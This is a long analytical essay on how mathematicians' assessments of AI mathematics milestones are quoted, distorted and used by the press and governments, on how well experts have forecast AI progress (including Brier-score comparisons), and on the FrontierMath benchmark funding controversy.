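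Tsimerman's essay included a caveat that was lost in Scientific American. He wrote that the proof "may indicate one way that AI systems have an edge": they can keep going in difficult territory for longer than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. But he added, "Of course this is not yet robustly true". The magazine's version was "AIs have an edge", without the "may" or the "not yet". Its wording differs slightly from the essay's, so Tsimerman may have given the reporter a blunter version himself. Results over the following months tended to support the blunter version, but readers in May couldn't have known that, or that in July he would announce he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI, as Quanta Magazine later reported.

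Gowers's remark about the *Annals of Mathematics* spread most widely. He said that if the journal had asked him for "a quick opinion", he would have recommended acceptance. The Decoder's headline, *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, repeated the idea but left out the "quick opinion" qualification. The headline was fair enough in this case, because Tsimerman, who knows the number theory, independently wrote that he would accept the paper for any journal.

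The remark also reached Chinese readers, through The Wall Street Journal and then the Shanghai outlet The Paper. The Paper's article, 南 (2026), *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, also quotes Gowers as saying that even if AI stops getting smarter, we have entered a new era in which people will find it harder and harder to compete. Gowers wrote that we have "still probably entered" such an era. It isn't clear who dropped the "probably" as his sentence passed through two newspapers and a translation.

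Mathematicians make these mistakes too. In *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, Devlin told readers of the Mathematical Association of America that the "number theorist Tim Gowers" had helped evaluate and confirm the result, which is roughly the opposite of what Gowers said about himself. Devlin also credited the chatbot with beating Erdős's exponent by about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, but that figure comes from the simplified proof in the companion paper. The model's proof gave no explicit figure. Devlin once wrote a paper with Erdős, so a lack of mathematical training is unlikely to explain these errors.

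Once a quotation is in print, other outlets can reuse it without interviewing the expert again. Litt told Scientific American that the unit distance proof was "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far", and Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reprinted this alongside a line from Alon's essay. The Nature feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), dated the same day as the Scientific American article, described Litt as relatively unimpressed by AI's results so far and critical of the hype. The two reports are consistent, since the Nature feature did not cover the proof, but someone who read only one of them would have a lopsided idea of Litt's views.

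Many caveats did reach the public, especially in longer articles. Scientific American reported Wood's view that the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one. It also reported her complaint that the model had failed to credit similar ideas in the literature. Gizmodo printed a long interview in which Sawin explained that outsiders did not know how much computing power OpenAI had used or how many problems it had tried. When asked how to read the next such announcement, he said that it is "probably less exciting than it sounds" but probably still somewhat exciting.

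However, some warnings seem to have stayed mostly in the paper. Wood pointed out that many of the authors had seen AI give wrong proofs in their own work, but readers without that experience could easily draw the wrong conclusion from this success.

Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought that the nine had wasted an opportunity. In *About that Erdős problem*, he pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public that week, amid a growing backlash against AI, and that hardly any of the essays touched on wider concerns. He gave some credit to Victor Wang, who had asked whether mathematicians want companies to use their freely available papers in this way, and noted a parenthetical remark by Gowers about cost and the environment. Harris has a point about who sets the question, because OpenAI asked nine eminent mathematicians how good the result was, and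 that is what the public heard them discuss. It seems a little harsh, though, to blame them for commenting on the proof when they were asked to.

### Terence Tao as the public face of mathematics

Tao is the person reporters are most likely to look for, although he was not one of the nine. Coda Story calls him a "de facto spokesperson for the mathematics community" and attributes this to his ability to talk to laypeople as well as mathematicians. In the spring of 2026, Peter Woit of Columbia, who blogs about mathematics and physics, wrote in *Some Notes on AI* that Tao had become "somewhat the public face" of research mathematicians on the subject. Woit added that he had not read most of what Tao was saying.

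Woit's behaviour helps explain how one person ends up in this position. He saw a lot of hype in the coverage of the Erdős problems, and knew from experience that you have to become something of an expert to find out what is behind it. He had no interest in that kind of mathematics and had better things to do, so he told his readers that he was the wrong person to discuss it. That was a sensible choice for Woit, but if most mathematicians make it, the public hears only from the few who don't, and their views may not be typical.

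Peter Scholze, for example, is about as eminent as Tao and has said that he considers AI's influence "strongly negative, for humanity, for democracy, and for the planet". Woit describes Tao's account of research as solving a problem by generating a proof, verifying it and then digesting it. Scholze, by contrast, looks for new frameworks in which the theorems become almost obvious, and the proofs serve mainly to check that he has found the right one. An AI that is very good at solving problems seems more of a rival to mathematicians who work the way Tao describes than to those who work like Scholze.

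Tao's own caveats also tend to disappear. In January 2026 he warned against reading too much into AI's successes with the Erdős problems. In May a column in the Daily Maverick (2026), a South African news site, presented "Tao's verdict" under the subheading "Ready for prime time". The column did list what Tao uses AI for, such as searching the literature, debugging code, making plots and testing whether an idea is worth pursuing. These are tasks for a very good assistant, but someone who only skimmed the subheadings would probably assume that AI was doing more advanced work.

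On 8 June Quanta Magazine published an article headlined "How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math". Its summary describes automated proof-checkers, which let people split a problem into small pieces and be confident that each piece is right. Tao is enthusiastic about those, but by the summer of 2026 most people took "AI" to mean chatbots rather than software like Lean. Later that summer Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that there would be some places where mathematicians should use AI, and that they should decide which. "We should not let external actors define those for us," he said, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

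Relying so heavily on one person is also risky. Quanta Magazine reported that by August Tao had stepped away from the Erdős problems community to get on with his work. Alon had stopped trying to solve the problems because he saw no point once AI could solve them. Both can still comment on announcements, but they will have less of the day-to-day experience that made their comments valuable.

### Who gets quoted and who is believed

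There is little systematic evidence on these questions, and most of it is older than the milestones. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets over the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study covers only Britain, and the proportions may have changed a lot since then because it predates ChatGPT by four years. Its findings do fit the unit distance coverage, in which the company made its announcement first and the academics then commented on it.

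People seem fairly willing to trust academics. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, and about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, which put these researchers among the most trusted groups. But the question was about developing AI, and someone might trust a professor to explain a proof but not to build a powerful machine, or the other way round.

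The best experiments on whether expert opinion changes people's minds concern subjects other than AI. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. In a typical experiment, only some participants read that nearly all scientists agree on a fact. Reading this moderately raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree (by 0.55 standard deviations) and slightly raised their own belief in the fact (by 0.12). An average person who had read the message would rank at about the 71st percentile of those who had not on the first measure, but only at about the 55th on the second.

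I would expect something similar with AI milestones, but that is a guess.

The nine mathematicians agreed that the proof was correct, which is easy to convey, but they did not agree on what it showed about AI, so a message could not report a consensus on that question. None of these experiments tested whether changing people's beliefs led them to support different policies, or whether any official adopted one.

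### Routes into government

Tao began advising the White House well before AI was solving Erdős problems, when he joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology under President Biden in 2021. In May 2023 the council set up a working group on generative AI, with Tao and the physicist Laura Greene as co-chairs. In April 2024 the council published *Supercharging Research*, a report on how AI could help scientists. Telling officials what a particular proof shows about a particular model is a different job. Other scientists advise governments through standing bodies, such as the panel behind the International AI Safety Report.

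In 2026 a much larger group of mathematicians publicly addressed governments through the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. The declaration grew out of a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands with 60 participants from ten countries. Sixteen of them, including Harris, began drafting it at the end of the week. According to Harris (2026), *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, they released it on 2 June after eight months of work and consultation, and more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it by 11 June. Tao and Scholze both endorsed it, which is good evidence of broad support because they talk about AI so differently. The International Mathematical Union also endorsed it.

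The 11-page text contains recommendations for several groups, which Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes:

- Mathematicians should disclose their use of AI and credit earlier work properly.
- Papers should all go through peer review.
- Governments should regulate the AI industry and help universities to keep up with companies, for instance through public funding.
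- AI companies should follow the declaration's principles too.

One argument for public funding is that companies may prefer problems that show off their models to problems that would advance mathematics. Jim Portegies, who led the project, also complained about secrecy. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but did not publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

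Harris complains that the media repeat industry publicity uncritically, but he does not list journalists among the groups that the declaration addresses. The seventh recommendation instead tells mathematicians that they "have a responsibility to support serious science journalism" and to explain AI-assisted results in public. Collas took on this responsibility in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), 17 pages of notes he wrote after a conversation with the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in July. He argues that software can check a proof, but that no machine can certify whether ten solved problems justify a claim about the system that solved them. Few mathematicians would probably do this much work for every columnist who contacts them.

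The New York Times, Science and Scientific American all covered the declaration on the day of its release. Although the declaration protested AI companies' influence, Scientific American opened its article with OpenAI's unit distance announcement from the previous month.

No study seems to show that an expert's reading of an AI milestone, or the declaration itself, changed a law, a budget or a regulation. Governments are making decisions in this area. The American defence research agency DARPA funds a programme called expMath to speed up progress in pure mathematics, and the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission includes a plan to use AI to unify physics "from Quarks to the Cosmos". Woit wrote on his blog that the physics plan "doesn't look at all promising". Signatures and press coverage show only that the mathematicians were heard. To show that experts had influenced such a programme,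 you would need something like minutes or drafts in which officials changed course after hearing from them.

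## How well experts have predicted AI progress

A government funding a five-year research programme has to guess what AI will be able to do in five years, and so does a student choosing a career in mathematics. The experts who assess AI milestones are the obvious people to ask, though judging a finished proof is very different from predicting the next one. People often treat an expert's good record of judging proofs as if it were a good record of making predictions.

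### Judging finished results

No one seems to have systematically counted how often experts have misjudged AI results. Going by the cases in mathematics, experts rarely make serious mistakes about whether a result is correct, and they misjudge whether it is new a little more often. The nine mathematicians' verdict on the unit distance proof has stood, for example, but Tao praised the solution to Erdős problem 281 before anyone noticed that an older one existed.

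Google DeepMind's system seemed to solve six of the ten problems in the first round of the First Proof challenge, but experts still disagreed about one of the six, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said the team had learned how difficult these proofs can be to check. The models sometimes cite a real theorem but overstate what it proves, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

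Experts have also underrated what an AI found. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, used DeepMind's AI to look for connections between two areas of topology, work that made the cover of Nature in 2021. His team's first conjecture was wrong because it left out a quantity the AI had picked up. The team "had just ignored it as a bit of noise", he told Live Science in 2025 (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*).

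Lackenby found his mistake because mathematicians can test a conjecture. No similar test exists for an expert's claim that a proof is creative, so experts' interpretations may be wrong more often than anyone knows.

Readers can easily mistake an expert's judgement about the present for a forecast. In the same Live Science article, Kevin Buzzard asked whether any AI system had ever told mathematicians something interesting that they didn't already know, and said that "the answer is no". Lackenby might have disagreed, but Buzzard did not say that the answer would stay the same. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. This was a fair description of the paper it covered, in which Claude had made progress on a related problem about prime numbers. Alpöge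 released his proof three months later. If he had guided the model for months, as Gary Marcus says, he may already have been working on it when the article appeared.

### Forecasts by individual experts

Tao made one of the best forecasts in June 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, he expected that "2026-level AI, when used properly" would be "a trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research and many other fields. He assumed it would have tools such as internet search and software for checking formal proofs.

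Tao's prediction was basically right for mathematics, though this was far from obvious halfway through the period. In September 2024 he compared an OpenAI model to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By November 2026 a mathematician and an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis together. Daniel Litt said that the models in First Proof had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their correct proofs, so one could still object to the word "trustworthy", but Tao's conditions covered this because Lean can reject the garbage. It is harder to say whether he was right about the other fields.

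He was less successful in 2024, when Epoch AI interviewed him, Tim Gowers, Richard Borcherds (another Fields medallist) and Evan Chen, an expert on the Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI was launching FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems by more than 60 mathematicians, on which the best model at the time scored about 2%. The interviewees made several predictions:

- Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. "I don't see that happening," he said.
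- Tao also expected that within about five years, mathematicians would be able to explain a proof to an AI system that would help them to formalize it.
- Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", but was sure only that it would take more than one year and almost sure that it would take less than a hundred.
- Gowers expected AI to be able to do everything a mathematician does at some point, but gave no date.

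About two years later, OpenAI said that most of the results it released in October 2026 had come from a single prompt to a single agent. People had chosen the problems, which is an important part of research, so Tao could argue that the work was not fully unassisted. But it was much closer to unassisted research than he had expected by 2027 or 2028. AI systems also learned to formalize proofs sooner than he expected. Aristotle was already turning GPT-5.2 Pro's informal arguments into Lean in January 2026.

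Borcherds's ten-year prediction has eight years left. However, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks that people will remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. If Yates is right, Borcherds was also much too cautious.

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few published in 2025, autonomously and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, risking three dollars for every dollar he could win. He would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he presumably thought the chance was no higher.

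Eleven months later, Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). The terms, set out in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), require AI to write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, without detailed guidance and for at most $100,000 in computing costs. Litt is the judge. In April 2026, traders on a play-money prediction market gave AI a 63% chance of meeting the terms. The next month, Gowers said he would have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals*. It was unclear whether that paper met the terms, because OpenAI had not disclosed what the proof cost, and the problem came from geometry although the proof was mostly number theory. The bet formally runs until March 2030.

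People who specialize in AI have also underestimated its progress, as Litt did. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett had previously offered to bet against people who expected AI to become extremely dangerous within a few years. Two people accepted, and both Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded by the end of 2023.

In 2025 Tao told Live Science that "in the next few years" AI systems would attempt hundreds or even tens of thousands of conjectures from the literature, and that a few of those they solved might be "quite high-profile". OpenAI did this about a year later with roughly 4,000 problems. But Tao also said it might take "20 or 30 years" before an AI could automatically produce a typical paper of the day. That now looks far too long, at least for papers whose main purpose is to prove a theorem.

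Tao's worst-looking forecast was about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came in November 2026. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that it might come in 2050.

Some people made bolder predictions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Later press coverage suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem. He was slightly too optimistic, since nobody had solved it by the summer of 2026, and OpenAI solved it first that September. Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic thought that people and AI together might solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann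 hypothesis by 2029, according to the notes *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*. Both men had a commercial reason to be optimistic, but both events happened even sooner than they predicted.

This is a small and biased sample of forecasts. Journalists are more likely to revisit a prediction that turned out to be strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong, so the sample shouldn't be used to estimate a success rate for Tao or anyone else.

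### The 2022 tournament and the Brier score

Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because the organizers record the questions and everyone's answers in advance. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity, with 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records of prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues first used the term for the top 2% of participants in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

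The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts put the probability of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The Brier score measures how far such a forecast was from the truth. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is (p − outcome)². A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. For the Olympiad question:

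- Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835
- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- Someone who answered 50%: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would therefore have beaten both groups by a wide margin. But one question is very weak evidence of forecasting skill. If a forecaster gives a probability of 8.6% to each of a hundred different events, we should expect eight or nine of them to happen. When they do, the forecaster gets a very poor score of 0.835 on each of those, but 0.007 on each of the others, for an average of about 0.08. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. The first forecaster is far better overall, but looks far worse on any one of the eight or nine events that happened.

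Nobody can score Tao's date of 2050 this way, because a date alone does not show how likely he thought an earlier proof was. One person who says "2050" might see a 20% chance of a proof by the end of 2026, and another a 1% chance. If a proof came by then, their Brier scores would be 0.64 and 0.98. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 forecasters answering *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI to solve a Millennium problem alone and have the solution published in a journal. That date does not show that they also gave a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030.

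Participants in the tournament also forecast AI scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Domain experts gave the results that AI systems achieved probabilities of 21.4% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 43.5% for QuALITY, while superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

These figures are presumably the chance of a score at least that high. If so, an ideal forecaster would average around 50% over many questions, because the true score should land above a good forecaster's median about half the time. Including the Olympiad, the domain experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, so both groups were too pessimistic about AI, especially the superforecasters.

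Four questions are still a small sample, and these four are closely related, so a forecaster who underestimates how fast language models will improve will probably be wrong about all of them. But there is other evidence of the same error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and similar tests, and the true results fell in "the far right tail" of their predictions.

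The tournament is weak evidence of how well mathematicians predict AI progress, because most of its "domain experts" were not mathematicians. The organizers recruited them from "various domains relevant to existential risk", and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives climatologists and nuclear policy experts as examples. A newspaper that reported the 8.6% as the view of "experts" might easily mislead readers about what those experts specialized in.

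By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On these, superforecasters were about as accurate as domain experts answering questions in their own fields, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change, or another that continued the current trend. Forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Domain experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

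### Forecasts for 2025

People did much better when they had to look only one year ahead. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI but not much. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
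| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

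The FrontierMath forecast of 40% by the end of the year was almost exact. The first two rows have two starting figures because OpenAI announced o3, a much better model, while the survey was open. That model raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so 40% was a less bold forecast for anyone who knew about it.

Respondents were unusually likely to expect rapid progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. This half's forecasts were only about as accurate as the other half's, even though AI improved so much during the forecast year. Respondents as a group still underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Epoch AI suggests that they did better on benchmarks partly because they had more data to extrapolate from.

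FrontierMath also shows that people can forecast a score accurately and still not know what it means for research. Even if people had known in December 2024 that the best model would score 40.7% a year later, few would have concluded that AI would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis within another eleven months.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel of 339 AI specialists, economists and others for monthly forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The median expert gave AI a 20.4% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. A separate group of superforecasters gave almost exactly the same answer for 2030.

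One of those superforecasters, Dan Mayland, explained his answers to the institute. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, but only 2% for 2027. He had noticed that under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, a solution counts only if at least two years have passed since its publication and mathematicians generally accept it. A solution would have had to come out by the end of 2025 to meet the 2027 deadline.

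Mayland will therefore almost certainly get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 for his 2% forecast, even though AI helped solve two Millennium problems in 2026. He deserves credit for reading the question carefully, but a reader who saw only the 2% would have learned nothing useful about mathematics.

For Navier–Stokes, forecasters who agreed entirely about AI's abilities might still have given different probabilities because they had different ideas of what counts as solved. OpenAI's proof relied on an external force that pushes the fluid. Scientific American reported that this solves the problem as the Clay institute wrote it, but not as many experts imagine it, so some of them may call it a loophole. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution.

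If a problem counts as solved once mathematicians accept the proof, several other forecasts can be scored now. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the users clearthis and Caracoa asked *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, with a deadline of July 2025. Another user asked a more general version, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). A small play-money market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, used a list of conjectures from Wikipedia. In the autumn of 2026, superforecasters on the institute's panel estimated the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year (reported by Williams).

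| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% (November 2025) | Yes | 0.384 |
| AI solves one of 129 major conjectures before 2027 | 13% (December 2025) | Yes | 0.757 |
| Another Millennium problem falls by the end of 2026 | 10% (superforecasters) | Yes | 0.810 |

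The forecasters who gave 1% were cautious and right. The superforecasters' 10% is more surprising, because they gave it after OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But their forecast covered only a few months, and mathematicians had solved just one Millennium problem in the 25 years before 2026, so it could have been reasonable but unlucky. It wasn't the only forecast to miss, though. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

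### Do poor forecasts mean poor interpretations?

An expert's failure to predict an AI milestone should reduce trust in their account of it if the error came from beliefs they also use to interpret results.

In 2025 Terence Tao told Live Science that if dozens of mathematicians had spent a long time on a famous problem, it was "probably not amenable to any of the standard counterexamples or proof techniques". But the following year, OpenAI's models disproved the unit distance conjecture and proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, largely by extending or combining known methods. So at least some famous problems had stayed open even though familiar techniques were nearly enough to solve them.

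An expert who shared Tao's belief would have expected these solutions to take longer. The same mistaken belief might then have led the expert to give the AI too much credit, by assuming that it must have had a great new idea to solve such a problem.

The counterargument is that forecasting requires knowledge that an interpreter doesn't need. A seismologist can explain last week's earthquake without being able to say when the next one will come. To predict the next AI milestone, you have to know how much companies will spend, what they will train their models to do, and how good their unreleased models already are. Before the first round of First Proof, the organizers found that the best public models could prove only two of the ten statements. Outsiders who built elaborate systems from public models managed one more. OpenAI's and Google's systems together solved as many as eight, at least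 partially. A mathematician who based predictions on public models was therefore starting from too low a baseline, however well they understood mathematics.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system for making forecasts, notes that subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own areas, and that skill at forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. Superforecasters did worse than domain experts on the tournament's AI questions. Disqualifying every interpreter who has made a bad forecast about AI would leave very few.

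This second argument is convincing for questions about the result itself. Litt's doubts in 2025 about what AI would achieve by 2030 are no reason to distrust him when he says that a proof is correct or that its main idea is old. He can examine the proof, and other number theorists can tell him if he is wrong.

It is much less convincing for claims about what a system can't do, because many of these are implicitly forecasts. In August 2026, for instance, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* said that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That could still be true of choosing good questions or supervising students, but many readers probably took it to mean that AI would not soon prove something that experienced mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

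Experts have usually underestimated AI progress in mathematics, so it makes sense to be more suspicious of "not for decades" than of "within a few years". But automatically adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would be a mistake. Raising all of the AI Digest's median forecasts for 2025 would have improved the one for computer security but worsened the one for fixing software, which was already seven points too high.

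## Independence, payment and access

Many of those forecasters had nothing to gain from being wrong, so a mistake alone is not evidence of bias. An expert is captured when their judgement shifts towards the interests of a party that pays, informs or flatters them. The test is whether the expert would have said something different without that tie, and whether what they did say is better for that party.

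This is hard to apply from outside, because capture, honest enthusiasm and ordinary error can all lead an expert to write the same sentence. Scott Aaronson, who was very enthusiastic about OpenAI's October release, had earlier spent two years working on AI safety at the company. A suspicious reader might see capture in that, but the release also settled a problem that his wife had long worked on, which gave him a reason to resent it. He may simply have been impressed.

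A disclosed collaboration is a tie that may or may not lead to bias. In November 2025, for example, Terence Tao published *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* with Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and two Google DeepMind researchers, Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner. They ran DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems, and it matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Tao could hardly have studied the system without DeepMind's cooperation. The author list discloses the tie, so readers can take it into account, though the list doesn't show how much the tie matters, if at all.

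### How a company can influence what experts say

The most obvious ways for a company to influence experts are to pay them or offer them jobs. It can also give them early access to a model or a result, which it can refuse next time, and make them sign a confidentiality agreement first. Even if everyone is honest, an expert who hopes to hear about the next result early may leave out a critical sentence.

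A company can also mislead the public without influencing any expert's judgement, by consulting experts it expects to be friendly or by quoting only the most enthusiastic. In the earlier example, an expert's endorsement raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 80%, because the expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Now suppose that a company consults nine such experts, who judge honestly and independently, and accurately quotes one who endorses the claim. The company will almost certainly find an endorsement if the claim is true, but it will also find one 87% of the time if the claim is false (1 − 0.8⁹). The quotation is therefore only about 15% more likely if the claim is true, and should raise the claim's probability from 50% to about 54%.

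A company that asks experts to assess its result can publish only the favorable opinions. The remedy is to publish all of them, as OpenAI did with the nine opinions on the unit distance proof. That doesn't help if the company chose the experts because it expected them to be pleased.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI paid mathematicians up to $1,000 for each problem they wrote for FrontierMath, which it launched in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work.

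Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores, but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

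Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the launch, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it announced o3 and the model's FrontierMath score. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a supporter but did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions until January 2025, after contributors and others had complained.

The contract only partly explains why the mathematicians knew so little about the funding. Epoch AI says it was always free to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told some of them, but not systematically, and did not name the company. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, wrote that the organization should have treated openness with the contributors as non-negotiable.

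Some people write hard problems to warn the public when AI becomes very capable. A contributor with that aim might reasonably have cared that the same problems can help a company build such AI sooner. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. But a company can learn a lot from a good test without training on it, by running each experimental model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score.

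The affair compromised the contributors' consent and gave OpenAI an advantage over competitors who could not see the problems. It also made o3's score harder to trust, because OpenAI had the solutions and had run the test itself. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

The mathematics was sound, and the problems were as difficult as Epoch AI had said. Critics suggested that OpenAI might have trained on the problems, but they produced no evidence that it had. Epoch AI kept its right to publish unflattering scores.

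The 50 withheld solutions offer only a little protection. A model that can solve 25% of problems of this kind could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% on 50 of them by chance. With that much variation, a modest unfair advantage would go unnoticed, though a model that had memorized the other solutions and could do nothing else would stand out.

Epoch AI apologised and changed its policy, promising to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information. Its complaints in 2026 about the AI companies' secrecy suggest that OpenAI's money had not deterred it from criticising them.

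### The weekend in Berkeley

OpenAI also commissioned a fourth and most difficult tier of FrontierMath, and in May 2025 Epoch AI invited 30 mathematicians to its offices in Berkeley, California, to finish it. Working in groups of six, they had two days to write problems that they could solve but that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, could not. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, each problem that defeated the model would earn its author $7,500. Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences told a columnist for the Financial Times that his expenses were paid and that he received $1,500 (*Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, 2025). Neither article explains why he received less than $7,500, though five people sharing one prize would get $1,500 each.

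Participants signed non-disclosure agreements and discussed the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because a problem sent by ordinary email might end up in a model's training data.

Epoch AI paid the mathematicians for problems that o4-mini failed to solve, which gave them a reason to want it to fail. Many of them came away impressed anyway, which makes their testimony more convincing than if they had been paid for each problem the model solved. Yang Hui He compared o4-mini to "a very, very good graduate student". Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, one of the meeting's leaders and judges, called its reasoning "frightening" and told Scientific American that colleagues had said such models were "approaching mathematical genius".

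Ono was also a freelance consultant for Epoch AI, a fact the magazine mentioned about halfway through the article. This gave him some interest in the weekend being seen as important, though anyone who attends a secret meeting has a similar interest.

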